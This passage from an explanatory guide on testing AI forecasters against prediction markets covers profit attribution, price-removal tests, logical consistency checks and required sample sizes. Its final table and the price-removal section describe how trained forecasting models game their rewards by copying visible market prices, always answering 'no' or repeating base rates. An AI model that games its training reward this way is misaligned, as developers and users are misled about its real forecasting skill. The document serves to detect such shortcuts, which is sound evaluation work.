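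But that regression forced the two weights to be positive and add up to 1, with no separate correction for biased prices. A forecaster that only corrected the favourite–longshot bias could therefore have received weight too. A stale market price can also lead the regression to give a forecaster weight.

### Where the profit comes from

A simulated profit can come from a few lucky longshots or from one rule applied without considering the question. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the Prophet Arena benchmark, measures the average return from staking $1 on whichever side the forecast rates as more likely than its price implies. If a contract's price is 5 cents, $1 buys 20 contracts, so one win earns a $19 profit, as much as 19 wins at even odds.

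The designer should therefore group the bets by price and side, then compare each group with a rule that buys every contract of that kind. Suppose a model makes 1,000 one-contract bets and earns $14 before fees, and 800 of them were No bets on events priced at 5 cents. At the payout rate that Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi, the rule would have earned about $12.80 on those 800 bets. If the model earned the same on them, its other 200 bets made only $1.20 in total, which could easily be luck.

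Profits from betting No are particularly suspect. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly resolve "no". A forecaster could therefore profit in those markets by favouring No without judging each question well. Profits spread across both sides and several price bands are better evidence of skill.

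Total profit also depends on which markets the model can trade. The six models tested by Zhang and colleagues lost far more on Kalshi, where they could trade only 29 selected series of markets, than on Polymarket, where they could search for markets to trade. The Polymarket test was shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

### Removing the price

If a model has learned to copy the market price, its forecasts will get much worse when it can't see the price. *AIA Forecaster* passes this test. With search, its Brier score on ForecastBench's market questions was 0.075 when it saw the price and 0.085 when it didn't, which is still better than the price's 0.096.

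Removing the price requires checking the evidence as well as the prompt. In Levy's price-label experiments, some summaries revealed the current price, and ten of the 1,024 summaries contained outdated prices. *AIA Forecaster* blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets.

The designer can also show the model a false price. If changing the price from 30% to 60% and keeping the other evidence the same moves the forecast from 32% to 58%, the model is mostly copying the price.

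### Negated and related questions

A model that has learned only the base rate may answer 27% both to "Will the bill pass?" and to "Will the bill fail to pass?". The two answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 54%. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) describes how to test for this. The tester asks the two questions separately, with the same evidence, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit the other.

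Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of this kind. They measured each violation by the profit that someone betting against the forecasts could guarantee. For example, if a model gives two rival parties a 60% chance each of winning an election, a trader can sell it a $1 contract on each party for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1. A pair of forecasts failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

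The table shows four of the rules. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, on questions from forecasting platforms. The last two columns show the correlation between violations and Brier scores across the forecasters tested. A correlation of 1 would mean that less consistent forecasters were always less accurate, in exact proportion.

| Rule | What must hold | Failures | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
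|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditional rule was the best guide to accuracy. The negation rule was unreliable, but checking it takes little compute and detects a model that ignores the content of the question.

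More recent systems still break these rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.047 on negated pairs for a GPT-5.1 forecaster with search, or a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. Some of this inconsistency was random variation between runs. Averaging ten runs reduced violations by 42% for sets of outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%, and by 53% for events where one implies another. A designer should therefore average several runs before concluding that a model has misunderstood the question.

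A forecaster can pass these checks even if its forecasts convey no information. One that always answers 50% passes the negation check. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a similar example for questions with three possible answers. A system that gives each answer a probability of 1/3, and its negation 2/3, satisfies every rule in that study's tests.

Consistency is also a poor target for training. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey particular rules, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. Yuan and colleagues removed every consistency violation by moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set, which improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

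### How many questions the tests need

Beating a good market by a small margin takes a large test set. Suppose the price is 50%, the true chance is 55% and the model correctly says 55%. Its Brier score is better than the market's by 0.0475 if the event happens and worse by 0.0525 if it doesn't. The average gain is

0.55 × 0.0475 − 0.45 × 0.0525 = 0.0025,

with a standard deviation of about 0.05. For the average gain to reach twice its standard error, the test needs

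(2 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² = 1,600 questions.

The regression needs about a quarter as many, because it only has to show that moving some way towards the forecast helps. The table gives approximate numbers for a model that is right whenever it disagrees with a price of 50%.

| Gap between forecast and price | Average Brier gain | Questions to beat the price | Questions for the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
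| 10 points | 0.0100 | 400 | 100 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 10,000 | 2,500 |

These are minimum figures. With 1,600 questions, the model has a 50% chance of reaching two standard errors, and an 80% chance requires about twice as many questions. Questions on which the model agrees with the market don't count toward these numbers. If it differs by five points on half the questions and agrees on the rest, the test needs 3,200 questions to include 1,600 that count.

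Larger disagreements also add noise when they are partly wrong. Li and colleagues compared two versions of Claude Opus on 1,501 questions and found a difference of 0.009, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 0.0025 would take about 16,000 questions. The live test in *AIA Forecaster* had only 64 resolved questions, too few to distinguish the forecaster's score of 0.100 from the market's 0.111. Comparing forecasts with closing prices can provide an answer sooner, but it tests whether the model predicts the market rather than the outcome.

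All these figures assume independent questions. As with the hidden coin, one lucky guess can pay off on every question that depends on the same event. With k questions per event and a correlation of ρ between their score differences, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the test needs 4,800 questions from 960 events instead of 1,600 independent questions. Some events have many more than five questions. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found up to 144 separate markets in a single Polymarket event.

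*AlphaBet* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole events. Its test set has 797 forecasts from 230 events. The team repeatedly draws 230 events at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the forecasts for each event together. This method doesn't account for shocks that affect several events, such as a market crash that decides many questions about cryptocurrency prices. A designer can also group such questions by date.

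### Matching the checks to the reward

The reward used in training indicates which shortcut to look for first.

| Training reward | Likely shortcut | Most useful checks | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary accuracy | Always answering "no", or extreme forecasts | Always "no"; base rate; calibration error | Good accuracy, but a Brier score worse than the base rate's |
| Brier or log score | Learning only the base rate, or copying a visible price | Murphy's decomposition; negation; removing the price | Better calibration with no gain in resolution, or a collapse without the price |
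| Profit in money | One blind rule, or exaggerated forecasts | Profit by price band and side; regression | Nearly all the profit comes from one kind of bet |
| Winning against the closing price | Nudging prices towards 0 or 1 | Nudged price; average Brier score | A high win rate with no better average score |
| Closing line value | Predicting the market's mistakes | Regression on outcomes; profit at resolution | Prices move towards the forecast, but c is near zero |
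| Agreement with a market price | Finding or copying someone else's forecast | Removing or changing the price; regression | Forecasts follow a false price |
| Agreement with historical frequencies | Repeating a table of past rates | Category base rates; changing the evidence | Forecasts ignore news that should change them |
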